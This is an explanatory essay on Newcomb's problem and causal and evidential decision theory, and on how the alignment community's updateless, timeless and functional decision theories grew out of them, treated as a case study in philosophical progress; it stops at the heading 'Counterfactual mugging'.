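# Updateless and functional decision theory as a case study in philosophical progress

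## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are theories of rational choice developed largely outside university philosophy departments. From about 2006, a small community concerned with AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) worked out the ideas behind them, mostly in public posts and comments. The programmer Wei Dai proposed UDT, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley later published FDT. Both theories deal with Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is correlated with something the choice does not cause, such as a prediction of that choice. Academic philosophers had been arguing about these problems since 1969, mainly as a dispute between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory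 (EDT).

### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which started a small craze among philosophers.

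An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this and wants only money.

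| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most people find the answer obvious but disagree about what it is. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who reported on the letters readers had sent in response to an earlier column. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed ways of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Surveys of professional philosophers still find large groups on both sides.

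### Expected utility and the word "if"

In both CDT and EDT, a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent lists the possible states of the world, judges how desirable the act's outcome would be in each, weights those judgments by probability and adds them up.

The difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use. Suppose a student reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not bother. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whatever she does. She needs the probability of passing if she studies and the probability of passing if she does not. The two theories differ over what "if" means in these probabilities.

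EDT, whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), reads it as ordinary conditional probability: how likely the state is, given the information that the agent performs the act. Writing A for an act, S for a state and D for the desirability of an outcome, the value of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(A & S)

where the sum runs over all the states and P(S | A) equals P(S & A) / P(A). An agent who follows EDT does whatever would be the best news about the world.

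CDT replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × D(A & S)

Here "A > S" abbreviates "if the agent were to do A, then S would obtain". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, Robert Stalnaker suggested this formula in a 1972 letter to the Princeton philosopher David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper elaborated it in print in 1978. They used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants. Lewis's own version, from 1981, dispenses with the counterfactuals. It divides the possibilities by how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act, and weights each such hypothesis K by its plain, unconditional probability:

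U(A) = Σ P(K) × D(K & A)

In Newcomb's problem the two versions of CDT agree.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an example to distinguish the two ways of supposing something. The supposition is that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who adds this to what they already believe, knowing that Germany never used such weapons, will conclude that something must have stopped their use, perhaps sabotage. Someone who asks what *would* have happened if the weapons programme had succeeded will conclude that Hitler would probably have used them. EDT relies on the first kind of supposing and CDT on the second.

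### Working the case

Nozick put no number on the predictor's reliability; he said only that the agent has enormous confidence in it. Let it be 99%, whichever choice the agent makes. For EDT, the act is evidence about the contents of the opaque box, so the probabilities change with the act. In dollars:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

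One-boxing wins by a wide margin.

For CDT, nothing the agent does now can alter what the predictor did earlier. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. That number goes into both calculations:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is, and the predictor's accuracy never enters the comparison.

The two theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If its accuracy is q, EDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000q and two-boxing at 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q, so it recommends one-boxing whenever q exceeds 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. The relevant accuracy is the average of the agent's confidence in the predictor given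 each of the two acts. A barely competent judge of character could exceed the 50.05% threshold, so the objection that no near-perfect predictor exists has never disposed of the problem.

### Dominance, and who ends up rich

Two-boxing can be defended without the formula for CDT. The opaque box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 in the first case, and $1,000 instead of nothing in the second. One act *dominates* another when it does better in every state, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

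But the student who decided not to study also had a dominance argument, and it was a bad one, so the principle must be restricted to cases where the states are independent of the acts. Defenders of one-boxing say that this means probabilistic independence, in which case dominance does not apply to Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the box are strongly correlated with the choice. Defenders of two-boxing say that it means causal independence, in which case dominance applies. The student's case does not settle which is right, since studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats this choice as what divides EDT from CDT.

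Two-boxers have a further argument, which Nozick already knew. A friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, and it seems odd to act against the advice of a better-informed friend. In 1982 Brian Skyrms added an awkward consequence of EDT, which is that an agent who follows it would pay a large fee to avoid finding out what is in the box. Having seen the contents, the agent would have nothing left to learn from its own choice and would take both boxes. A good predictor would foresee that and leave the million out.

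One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), named this taunt and gave the two-boxer's reply. Two-boxers never had a chance at the million, he wrote, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." The opaque box was already empty when they chose, so taking both boxes got them the most money they could get. The textbook compares this to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket does not make anyone rich.

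The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that CDT's defenders can also agree that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, while still insisting that the act of one-boxing is irrational. On this view, the two-boxer who goes home with $1,000 made the rational choice, and the mistake was failing to cultivate that disposition earlier.

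Lewis also wanted to convince both sides that a good enough predictor can always make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. The one-boxers' wealth would then not show that one-boxing is rational. He concluded that the obvious argument for this fails. Suppose the predictor instead announces that the million will go only to people who make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. Once an agent believes that a choice goes with a million, that choice becomes the best news available, and EDT recommends it. The predictor would have to reward a choice for being irrational while the announcement made it rational, which is impossible. One-boxers can therefore consistently hold that rational people do not foreseeably end up poor, and two-boxers can consistently deny it. Lewis, a convinced two-boxer himself, called this "a standoff".

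### The smoking lesion and the copies

People's intuitions about Newcomb's problem were split, so each side looked for cases in which the other side's theory gives an answer that hardly anyone can accept.

The standard case against EDT is the *smoking lesion*. Imagine, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer. A gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, which is why smokers get cancer more often. An agent who believes this enjoys smoking a little and dreads cancer a great deal. Should the agent smoke? *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supplies numbers. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9, and abstaining with cancer −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that the agent smokes and 0.2 given that the agent abstains. Then:

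V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

EDT therefore recommends abstaining, although abstaining protects nobody. Smoking is better by 1 whether or not the agent has the gene. Lewis had this kind of verdict in mind when he accused the theory of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Nozick had used a similar case from the start, in which a man does not know which of two men is his father. One died of an inherited disease whose gene also brings a scholarly temperament, so the son decides against graduate school and becomes a baseball player, to make it less likely that he carries the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild".

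Defenders of EDT reply with the *tickle defence*. If the gene causes smoking by causing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice the desire. Noticing it is already evidence of the gene, and acting on it provides no further evidence, so the two conditional probabilities become equal and EDT permits smoking. The defence works only to the extent that the gene acts through something the agent can detect. It also doesn't change EDT's recommendation to one-box, because an agent who knows its own desires may still be unsure what the predictor foresaw.

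Nozick, who favoured dominance reasoning himself, warned in Gardner's column against arguing straight from the smoker's case to Newcomb's problem. Whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who argues from the clear case must therefore explain why the other looks harder, without giving a reason to treat the two differently.

CDT has the most trouble with a *prisoner's dilemma* between identical copies. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In Lewis's version, each player may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* player leaves the $1,000. Suppose the players are exact copies who reason in the same way from the same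 information. CDT holds the copy's choice fixed, so it recommends taking the $1,000, which makes the agent $1,000 richer whatever the copy does. Both copies therefore take it and get only $1,000 each, when they would have received $1,000,000 each if both had left it. EDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because an agent who leaves it can expect its copy to do the same.

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice does not affect it. The most direct way to predict someone is to build a replica, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or "a pattern of bits in a computer". A second player who thinks like the first is also a kind of replica, so that player's choice serves as the prediction. Lewis held that it is rational to take the thousand however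 alike the two players are.

Many people who accept two-boxing find this harder to accept, because they can't blame an eccentric predictor for rewarding irrationality. If the players are two runs of one deterministic program with the same input, they cannot choose differently, yet CDT compares the options by supposing that one player changes its choice while the other does not. A defender of CDT will reply that this is what causal independence means, and that each player would still have been $1,000 better off taking the money.

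### A dispute on the record

Decision theorists had developed the main positions by the early 1980s. The literature kept growing, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that philosophers have debated the question for more than 50 years "with no consensus in sight".

The people who took up Newcomb's problem in the 2000s did so because they expected that someone would eventually build machines able to inspect and rewrite their own decision procedures, and they wanted to know which procedure such a machine should have. Software is routinely copied exactly, and a predictor may need only the source code to work out what a program will do. They also argued in public, and much of their work survives in dated posts and comments. These include proposals they later gave up, which journal articles usually leave out. That makes the work good material for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy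 is, how it makes progress and what makes its methods reliable.

We can ask several questions about this record without settling how many boxes to take. Which steps in the reasoning advanced a long-stalled dispute? Do academic philosophers, who knew the older literature better than the newcomers did, accept the results? What can we learn from the episode about philosophical method, including whether anyone could state that method explicitly enough to formalize it?

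## First episode: asking which agent to build

Defenders of CDT treated cultivating a disposition to one-box as a side issue that didn't change their verdict on the act. The newcomers of the 2000s started with the design question of which decision procedure it would be best to build into a machine, and they judged particular acts by the answer.

The computer scientist Gary Drescher had come close to it in his book *Good and Real* (2006), which treats people as deterministic machines. He argued that such a machine can have good reason to act for the sake of something its act does not cause, and defended one-boxing on that ground. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced UDT on the forum LessWrong, began by asking readers to imagine themselves as an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code and a record of everything it has observed, and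 it must choose an output. While a person in front of two boxes can ask what it is rational to do now, the algorithm chooses for every time anyone runs it on that input, including in a predictor's simulation.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difference without involving someone who gives away millions. An agent is dying of thirst in the desert and is carrying no money. A driver stops and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine there. The driver cares only about money and can't enforce the deal, but is very good at telling whether people will pay. If the driver expects the agent to refuse to pay, the agent stays in the desert and dies.

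Suppose the agent values survival at $1,000,000.

| | Driver expects payment and gives the lift | Driver expects refusal and drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay in the city | $999,000 | $0 |
| Agent who would refuse in the city | $1,000,000 | $0 |

At the cash machine, the agent has already survived. Paying costs $1,000 and brings nothing in return, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT recommends the same, because the agent already knows about the rescue and paying would bring no further good news. Both theories therefore produce agents whom a competent driver leaves behind. If the driver judges each kind of person correctly 99% of the time, their prospects before the driver stops are:

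agent who would pay = 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010

agent who would refuse = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Now suppose the agent is a program that can edit its own code, and it considers the problem before it gets near the desert. An edit made then would affect what the driver later sees, which is ordinary causation of the kind CDT counts. CDT therefore recommends that the agent replace CDT with a procedure that pays the driver. The agent would pay up to $979,010 for the chance to make this edit. The edit is worth making whenever the driver's accuracy exceeds 50.025%, so the driver needs to be only slightly better than chance.

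### Wanting to be a different agent

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) calls a decision procedure *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent that uses it would wish to have a different one, and *reflectively consistent* otherwise. A two-boxer who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets not being a one-boxer is reflectively inconsistent, even if unable to change.

Yudkowsky showed with an example that reflective inconsistency is not always a fault. A mind-reading superintelligence threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Any sensible agent would modify itself to choose alphabetically on that occasion, but this is no objection to considering consequences. The superintelligence rewards a way of thinking, and someone could devise a similar threat against any decision procedure.

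So Yudkowsky restricted the test to problems that he considered fair. In a *decision-determined* problem, the outcome may depend on what the agent chooses in the decisions it faces, but on no other property of the agent. Two agents who would choose alike then have the same prospects, however they reached their choices. The hitchhiker's problem is decision-determined, and so is Newcomb's problem if the predictor responds only to the choice. (Nozick's original version isn't, because his predictor also leaves the box empty for anyone who would decide by flipping a coin.) Yudkowsky contrasted these with *action-determined* problems, where only acts already performed can affect the outcome. CDT does as well as any procedure on action-determined problems, so a CDT agent who faced nothing else would never want to change its procedure, but one who faced decision-determined problems in general would.

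Defenders of CDT knew about the wish and did not think it mattered. In a 1999 book, the philosopher James Joyce imagined Irene, a one-boxer, asking Rachel, a two-boxer, whether she wishes she were more like Irene. Rachel admits that she does, but Joyce wrote that she is wishing for Irene's options, which doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky replied that Rachel wishes to be like Irene only in being someone who takes one box, not in her genes or way of reasoning, and that Rachel's own choice is about to settle whether she is such a person. Joyce's Rachel regards her type as a fixed fact, like a blood group, which her choice reveals but cannot change. Joyce and Yudkowsky both understand the set-up, but they disagree about whether agents decide what kind of chooser they are.

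Yudkowsky also used commitments to answer Nozick, who had challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking case. A CDT agent would commit in advance to taking one box but has no reason to commit to abstaining from smoking. EDT has a similar problem in a case Yudkowsky called Newcomb's Soda. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, chosen at random. One soda causes an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will receive $1,000,000. The other causes a craving for vanilla and carries no reward, but anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When the ice cream arrives, EDT values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. Before the subject drinks, a decision about ice cream is no evidence about the soda, so EDT values chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla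 at $501,000. An EDT agent would therefore commit to vanilla in advance and later wish to eat chocolate.

Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla. The sample is tiny and informal, but the majority's combination of answers fits neither CDT nor EDT. An agent following either theory would nonetheless commit to that combination beforehand.

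A two-boxer can object that an early commitment causes the prediction while a late choice does not, so they are different acts and an agent can consistently value them differently. Yudkowsky accepted the causal difference but replied that the agent wants money, and it leaves with the same amount however it came to take one box.

### Son of CDT

A CDT agent that rewrites itself would not become a UDT agent or anything close to one. Alignment researchers call the rewritten agent "Son of CDT", and it retains some of CDT's features.

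Suppose the agent edits its code at noon and will play two Newcomb games in the afternoon. One predictor scanned its code at eleven and has already set up the boxes. The other will scan it at one. The agent can still influence the later scan, so it writes an instruction to take one box in that game. It cannot influence the earlier scan, and taking both boxes in that game will yield $1,000 more whatever the predictor put in the opaque box, so it writes an instruction to take both. The edited agent then takes one box in one game and both in the other, though the games differ only in the time of the scan. A good predictor at eleven would have worked out what the agent was going to write at noon and left the opaque box empty.

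An updateless agent takes one box in both games because it evaluates its outputs from its prior, in which its code is connected with both predictions. Son of CDT plans ahead for whatever it may observe after noon, but it treats everything that happened before noon as CDT would. It therefore defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself made at eleven, but may cooperate with a copy made at one.

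How much this matters depends on how closely anyone modelled the agent before it changed its mind. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), a post on the same forum, argues that it hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has modelled them closely enough for those earlier predictions to count. This argument is weaker for software, because developers can keep old versions and run them again.

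### Choosing the output of a computation

Son of CDT pays the driver because its parent added an instruction to do so. Yudkowsky wanted a single rule that would produce the good results without such patches. He outlined one, timeless decision theory (TDT), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Under TDT, an agent should choose as though its choice determined the output of the abstract computation it runs, wherever that computation takes place.

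Yudkowsky began with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows everything about their initial state but has not worked out the product. In a standard causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, two events are independent once all their causes are known, provided neither affects the other. Seeing the Mars display should therefore not change what the observer expects on Venus. But an observer who sees 56,088 on Mars will expect 56,088 on Venus. The observer must still have been uncertain about something common to both displays, namely the product. Such uncertainty, about a fact that follows from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed, is called logical uncertainty. To represent it, Yudkowsky gave the product its own node in the graph, with arrows to both displays.

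TDT's central step is to treat the agent's own decision in the same way. When a CDT agent considers an act, it imagines setting the physical act to some value and leaves everything upstream as it was. A TDT agent imagines setting the node for the output of its computation. With ">" for the counterfactual, as in the formula for CDT, and the sum running over the outcomes O, it picks the act A that maximizes

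Σ U(O) × P(this computation outputs A > O)

where U(O) is the utility of the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the node has an arrow to the agent's act and another to the predictor's simulation, so the output "one box" comes with a full box. Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma hang from one node, and they cooperate. In the smoking lesion, the gene does not depend on what the computation outputs, so a TDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky counted Parfit's hitchhiker among the cases the theory solves, since the driver's forecast in the desert and the act at the cash machine depend on a single output.

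*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* listed several gaps in the theory. TDT had no general method for drawing the graph when one computation only resembles another or reasons about it in broad terms. To evaluate any option other than the one it will choose, the agent must also imagine a fixed computation returning an output that it logically cannot return.

A commenter soon found a case in which TDT itself is reflectively inconsistent. A powerful being sets up a one-off prisoner's dilemma and invites the agent to submit a program. If both players cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The other programs run TDT and cannot change. Each correctly assigns a 50% chance to meeting another TDT program and a 50% chance to meeting the submitted one. If the agent submits a CDT program, each TDT program calculates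 that cooperating is worth 2.5 on average, while defecting would be worth only 1 because the other TDT programs would defect too. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program defects against them and gets 6. A submitted TDT program would cooperate and get 5. An agent running either theory would therefore prefer to submit CDT.

Yudkowsky answered that the case falls outside the class of problems for which he had claimed consistency, because the opponents respond to how the submitted program reasons and not just to what it does. The answer is fair, but it makes the result depend on how he defined the class. LessWrong's reference entry *Timeless Decision Theory* (2025) records that FDT has since replaced TDT.

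### Problems as tests that a procedure can take

The design question needs an account of what it means to put a procedure into a problem and see how well it does. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who has defended UDT for years, developed one in an early 2026 essay. He distinguishes three views of what decision theory is for. On the *advice stance*, it is the study of good advice for someone facing a choice. On the *design stance*, it is the study of which procedure would choose well across a wide range of problems if someone built it. On the *naturalist stance*, it should help us understand agency as a phenomenon in the world.

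Someone who gives advice starts from what Demski calls a decision-point, which consists of the agent's beliefs and preferences at a given moment and the acts available. Many philosophers would call this a decision problem, but Demski reserves that term for something larger. A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to acts, and a decision problem is a function from decision procedures to worlds, possibly with an element of chance. The problem calls the procedure at one or more decision-points and returns a complete history of what happened, including how much utility the agent got. It may call the procedure on situations that never arise, as a predictor does, but it may not use the procedure's source code. This last condition serves much the same purpose as Yudkowsky's decision-determination.

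Transparent Newcomb, which Drescher had discussed, shows what the larger notion adds. Both boxes are transparent, and the small one always holds $1,000. The predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. It puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent would then leave the small one, and nothing otherwise. The agent looks and sees a full box. At this decision-point CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and the agent has nothing left to find out. UDT recommends leaving the small box. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, and agents who take the $1,000 whenever the large box is empty, the two ways of responding to a full box are worth:

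leave the small box = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

take both boxes = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One possible objection is that if the predictor never errs, an agent who would take both boxes never sees a full one, so the problem as described never happens to it. The smoking lesion has a similar defect. If everyone follows CDT and knows the facts, everyone smokes, and smoking is no longer evidence of the gene. A CDT agent who is told that 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers get cancer must conclude either that the figures are wrong or that they do not apply to people who reason as it does. Yudkowsky raised this doubt in 2010, when he asked how the correlation could arise in a population of causal decision theorists, and he had to invent a population of instinctive EDT agents to rescue the example. Demski had set the smoking lesion aside for years because of this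 doubt, but transparent Newcomb still seemed well defined to him, and he wanted to know what distinguishes the two problems.

His answer is *calibration*. A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the procedure is given match the frequencies that result when it runs. Anyone can run transparent Newcomb on any procedure, because the predictor works out what the procedure would do on seeing a full box and fills the box accordingly. If the agent then sees a full box, it is right to believe that the box is full. Running the smoking lesion on CDT, however, requires giving it false statistics. Demski argues that it would be unfair to misdescribe a situation to an agent and then blame it for choosing badly. If a troublesome problem cannot be posed to a procedure, he usually counts that in the procedure's favour, because a designer need not worry about situations that cannot arise, though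 he allows that there will be exceptions.

Lewis had resisted such a requirement. He granted that the tickle defence rules out Newcomb problems for a fully rational agent who knows its own mind, but he thought decision theory should also help people whose self-knowledge is imperfect. Demski takes this to be the advice stance, since an adviser has to help whoever turns up, while a designer would not introduce flaws on purpose. Demski admits that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, but he would give up calibration only for a more realistic requirement that guarantees what an agent will eventually learn.

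The argument also needs an exact definition of calibration, and this weakens it somewhat. A looser version requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate given what it has observed, and allows a predictor to ask what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs. A stricter version requires every belief the problem gives the agent to be accurate, even in a predictor's simulation, so a simulated agent must know that the full box in front of it may be imaginary. The stricter version favours theories that update on observations, because it guarantees agents enough information to choose well while updating. Demski prefers the looser version because he considers it more general, but says he could come to think the two equally expressive.

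He also concedes a larger drawback. UDT defines a best procedure for each problem that is calibrated in his preferred sense, but it doesn't define one procedure that is best for all of them. This is because UDT evaluates policies from a prior, which whoever builds the agent must supply because the problem doesn't. CDT and EDT use the beliefs an agent has at the moment of choice, though CDT also needs causal information. The drawback is small for designs that come with a prior anyway, as many Bayesian ones do. It is larger if the agent's basic concepts will change as it learns. No one has settled what a realistic prior should contain, such as which mathematical truths it should include.

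A statistician has arrived at a similar test by a different route. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists rank theories without saying what it means for one to do well. He takes the position of a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow a given theory, through education for example, and scores each theory by the average utility that would result. In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which switching the population from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. Then

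score of CDT − score of EDT = x − zΔ

and CDT wins only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. For a predictor that is equally reliable about both choices after the switch, this is the same as Lewis's threshold of 50.05%. But a predictor might go by age, sex and education, and have an excellent record in the population as it is. If teaching people a new theory would leave those forecasts unchanged, Δ is zero and CDT comes out $1,000 ahead. A predictor's track record therefore does not answer the design question. The designer needs to know whether the forecast would respond to a change in the agent. Sjölander's agents act independently of one another, so his result does not extend to copies in a prisoner's dilemma.

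### Has the subject changed?

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the design question is a good one, but different from the question CDT and EDT answer. His *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) uses a distinction from moral philosophy between a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, which someone follows when choosing. In chess, checkmate is the criterion of winning, but a player also needs rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. CDT and EDT are criteria for acts, so if FDT is a claim about the best procedure, MacAskill says it "is not playing the same game".

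MacAskill proposes *global CDT*, which applies CDT's standard to anything one might evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. In the hitchhiker's case, global CDT can endorse being the sort of person who pays and still hold that the right act in the city is to keep the money. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because one evaluates a character and the other an act. MacAskill adds that the best procedure depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope that their daughter followed something else. A human brain also couldn't carry out the calculations of any of these theories from moment to moment, so the best procedure for a person is a collection of heuristics. Yudkowsky's restriction to fair problems excludes the burning example but doesn't address the point about heuristics, and MacAskill points out that Yudkowsky and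 Soares later admitted they could not define fair problems precisely.

Some alignment researchers agree with much of this. In 2019 Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported fellow researcher Paul Christiano's view that the two camps mostly disagree about which questions decision theory should answer. Shlegeris wondered whether sceptics of updateless theories would accept that nobody should build a CDT agent. A reader sympathetic to CDT replied that they did, and that they knew of no other CDT supporter who wanted AI systems to follow the theory consistently. This is one person's report, but it fits with CDT, which itself recommends building a different kind of agent.

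On this view, the confusion arises because three subjects share the name "decision theory". *Normative* decision theory asks what makes a choice rational, *constructive* decision theory asks how to make something that chooses well, and *descriptive* decision theory asks how people and other agents actually choose. Cole Wyeth divides the field further in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*. An action theory identifies the best action, and a policy theory identifies the best policy when the environment may read it. An agent theory covers how to build an agent physically, including limits on its computing power. The hitchhiker problem belongs to policy theory, while MacAskill's point about heuristics belongs to agent theory, where UDT in its pure form has little to offer.

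Demski considers these to be perspectives on one subject, and he rejects the peace settlement. He first replied in a comment under MacAskill's critique. He wrote that a decision problem should always come with a definite way of getting agents into it, which he calls its construction, and that a theory should be tested by how agents do across the whole construction. The description of the hitchhiker at the cash machine includes a driver who lets some people die, so the people who never reached the city belong in the average. That average is 989,010 for those who would pay and 10,000 for those who would refuse. In 2026 he added an argument from the naturalist stance. Something is an agent because its many decisions serve common purposes, as an animal's organs do, so good advice should not set those decisions against each other. But under global CDT, the agent in the desert should become a payer,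 and yet paying is a mistake.

A defender of global CDT can accept those averages but deny that they bear on the act, because the person at the cash machine has already survived and isn't choosing how hitchhikers fare in general. Demski's argument about conflict also depends on what the agent wants. He grants that an agent may care only about the world it finds itself in, and he thinks such an agent should update fully. The claim that the best act always matches the best policy therefore needs an assumption about the agent's values, and the design stance doesn't provide one.

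Another response is to concede the charge of irrationality. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests leaving the word "rational" to the philosophers and giving the newer work its own name. Under commitment theory, one resolves now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Someone who has made this resolution pays the driver while agreeing that the payment is irrational. The post argues that commitment theory matches FDT's recommendations in practice without making FDT's claims about what is rational, although its author thinks the original view is nearer the truth. Commitment theory also preserves the idea that there is a single insight here, which global CDT splits into separate verdicts on acts, rules and characters. One commenter objected that what counts as rational is part of what one ought to do, and matters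 more than making the recommendations palatable. The commenter argued that nobody should concede it before ruling out a better account of rationality.

Asking which agent to build produced agreement that fifty years of argument about Newcomb's problem had not. Nobody in these exchanges wants to build a machine that is left to die in the desert because it would refuse to pay $1,000 once rescued. But the agreement covers only cases where building the agent can influence the prediction. If the predictor made its scan at eleven o'clock, a designer who reasons by CDT at noon will write code that takes both boxes, and a designer who reasons by UDT will write code that takes one. Each can show that their design is best by their own standard. Choosing a design is itself a decision, so the designers face the same dispute and must settle which moment's beliefs to judge a design by. Yudkowsky acknowledged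 in 2010 that he knew of no formal framework for calculating the expected utility of whole decision procedures. Demski's functions from procedures to worlds provide part of one, but someone must still choose the problems and the prior.

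## Second episode: choosing policies without updating

An agent that follows CDT, EDT or TDT updates its beliefs on what it observes, then picks the best option according to the updated beliefs. A UDT agent keeps weighing its options by the beliefs it started with, even after it learns that some of the possibilities in them are false. Wei Dai and several others arrived at this approach from different starting points, even though it looks likely to produce bad decisions. In most ordinary situations, it recommends the same choices as updating does.

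### Puzzles about copies

Newcomb's problem was only one of Dai's starting points. The problems he listed in 2012 as motivations for UDT include how a mind that can copy itself should make decisions, Sleeping Beauty, the Doomsday argument and the absent-minded driver (a puzzle about a motorist who cannot remember which exits he has passed). Many of the problems on his list involve *anthropic reasoning*, which concerns what people can infer from the fact that they exist and are where they are.

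In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again during the experiment. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What probability should she then give to heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because she can't tell the three possible awakenings apart and only one of them follows heads.

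The Doomsday argument starts from a person's place in the order of births. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived so far. If many trillions of people will eventually have lived, everyone alive today is among the very earliest, which would be a surprising coincidence. So, according to the argument, humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise have thought.

Reasoning like a thirder also has an odd result, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated with the story of a *presumptuous philosopher*. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories. On one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. He says that our own existence favours theories with more observers, so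 the second theory is already about a trillion times more probable.

In ordinary updating, evidence rules out possible worlds. When Beauty wakes up, she can't rule out either result of the coin toss, and halfers and thirders disagree about how she should divide her probability among the awakenings she might be experiencing. Dai asked what an agent in her position should do, and tried to answer without first settling what she should believe.

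Dai had posted an early form of the idea to a mailing list in 2001. He recalled thinking that it was a very alien way to reason and that probably nobody could practise it even if it worked. He reached it through the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. If the hypothesis is right, no choice can affect which structures exist. He concluded that the consequences of a choice could only be logical, meaning the facts that follow from a certain computation having a certain output.

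### Counterfactual mugging

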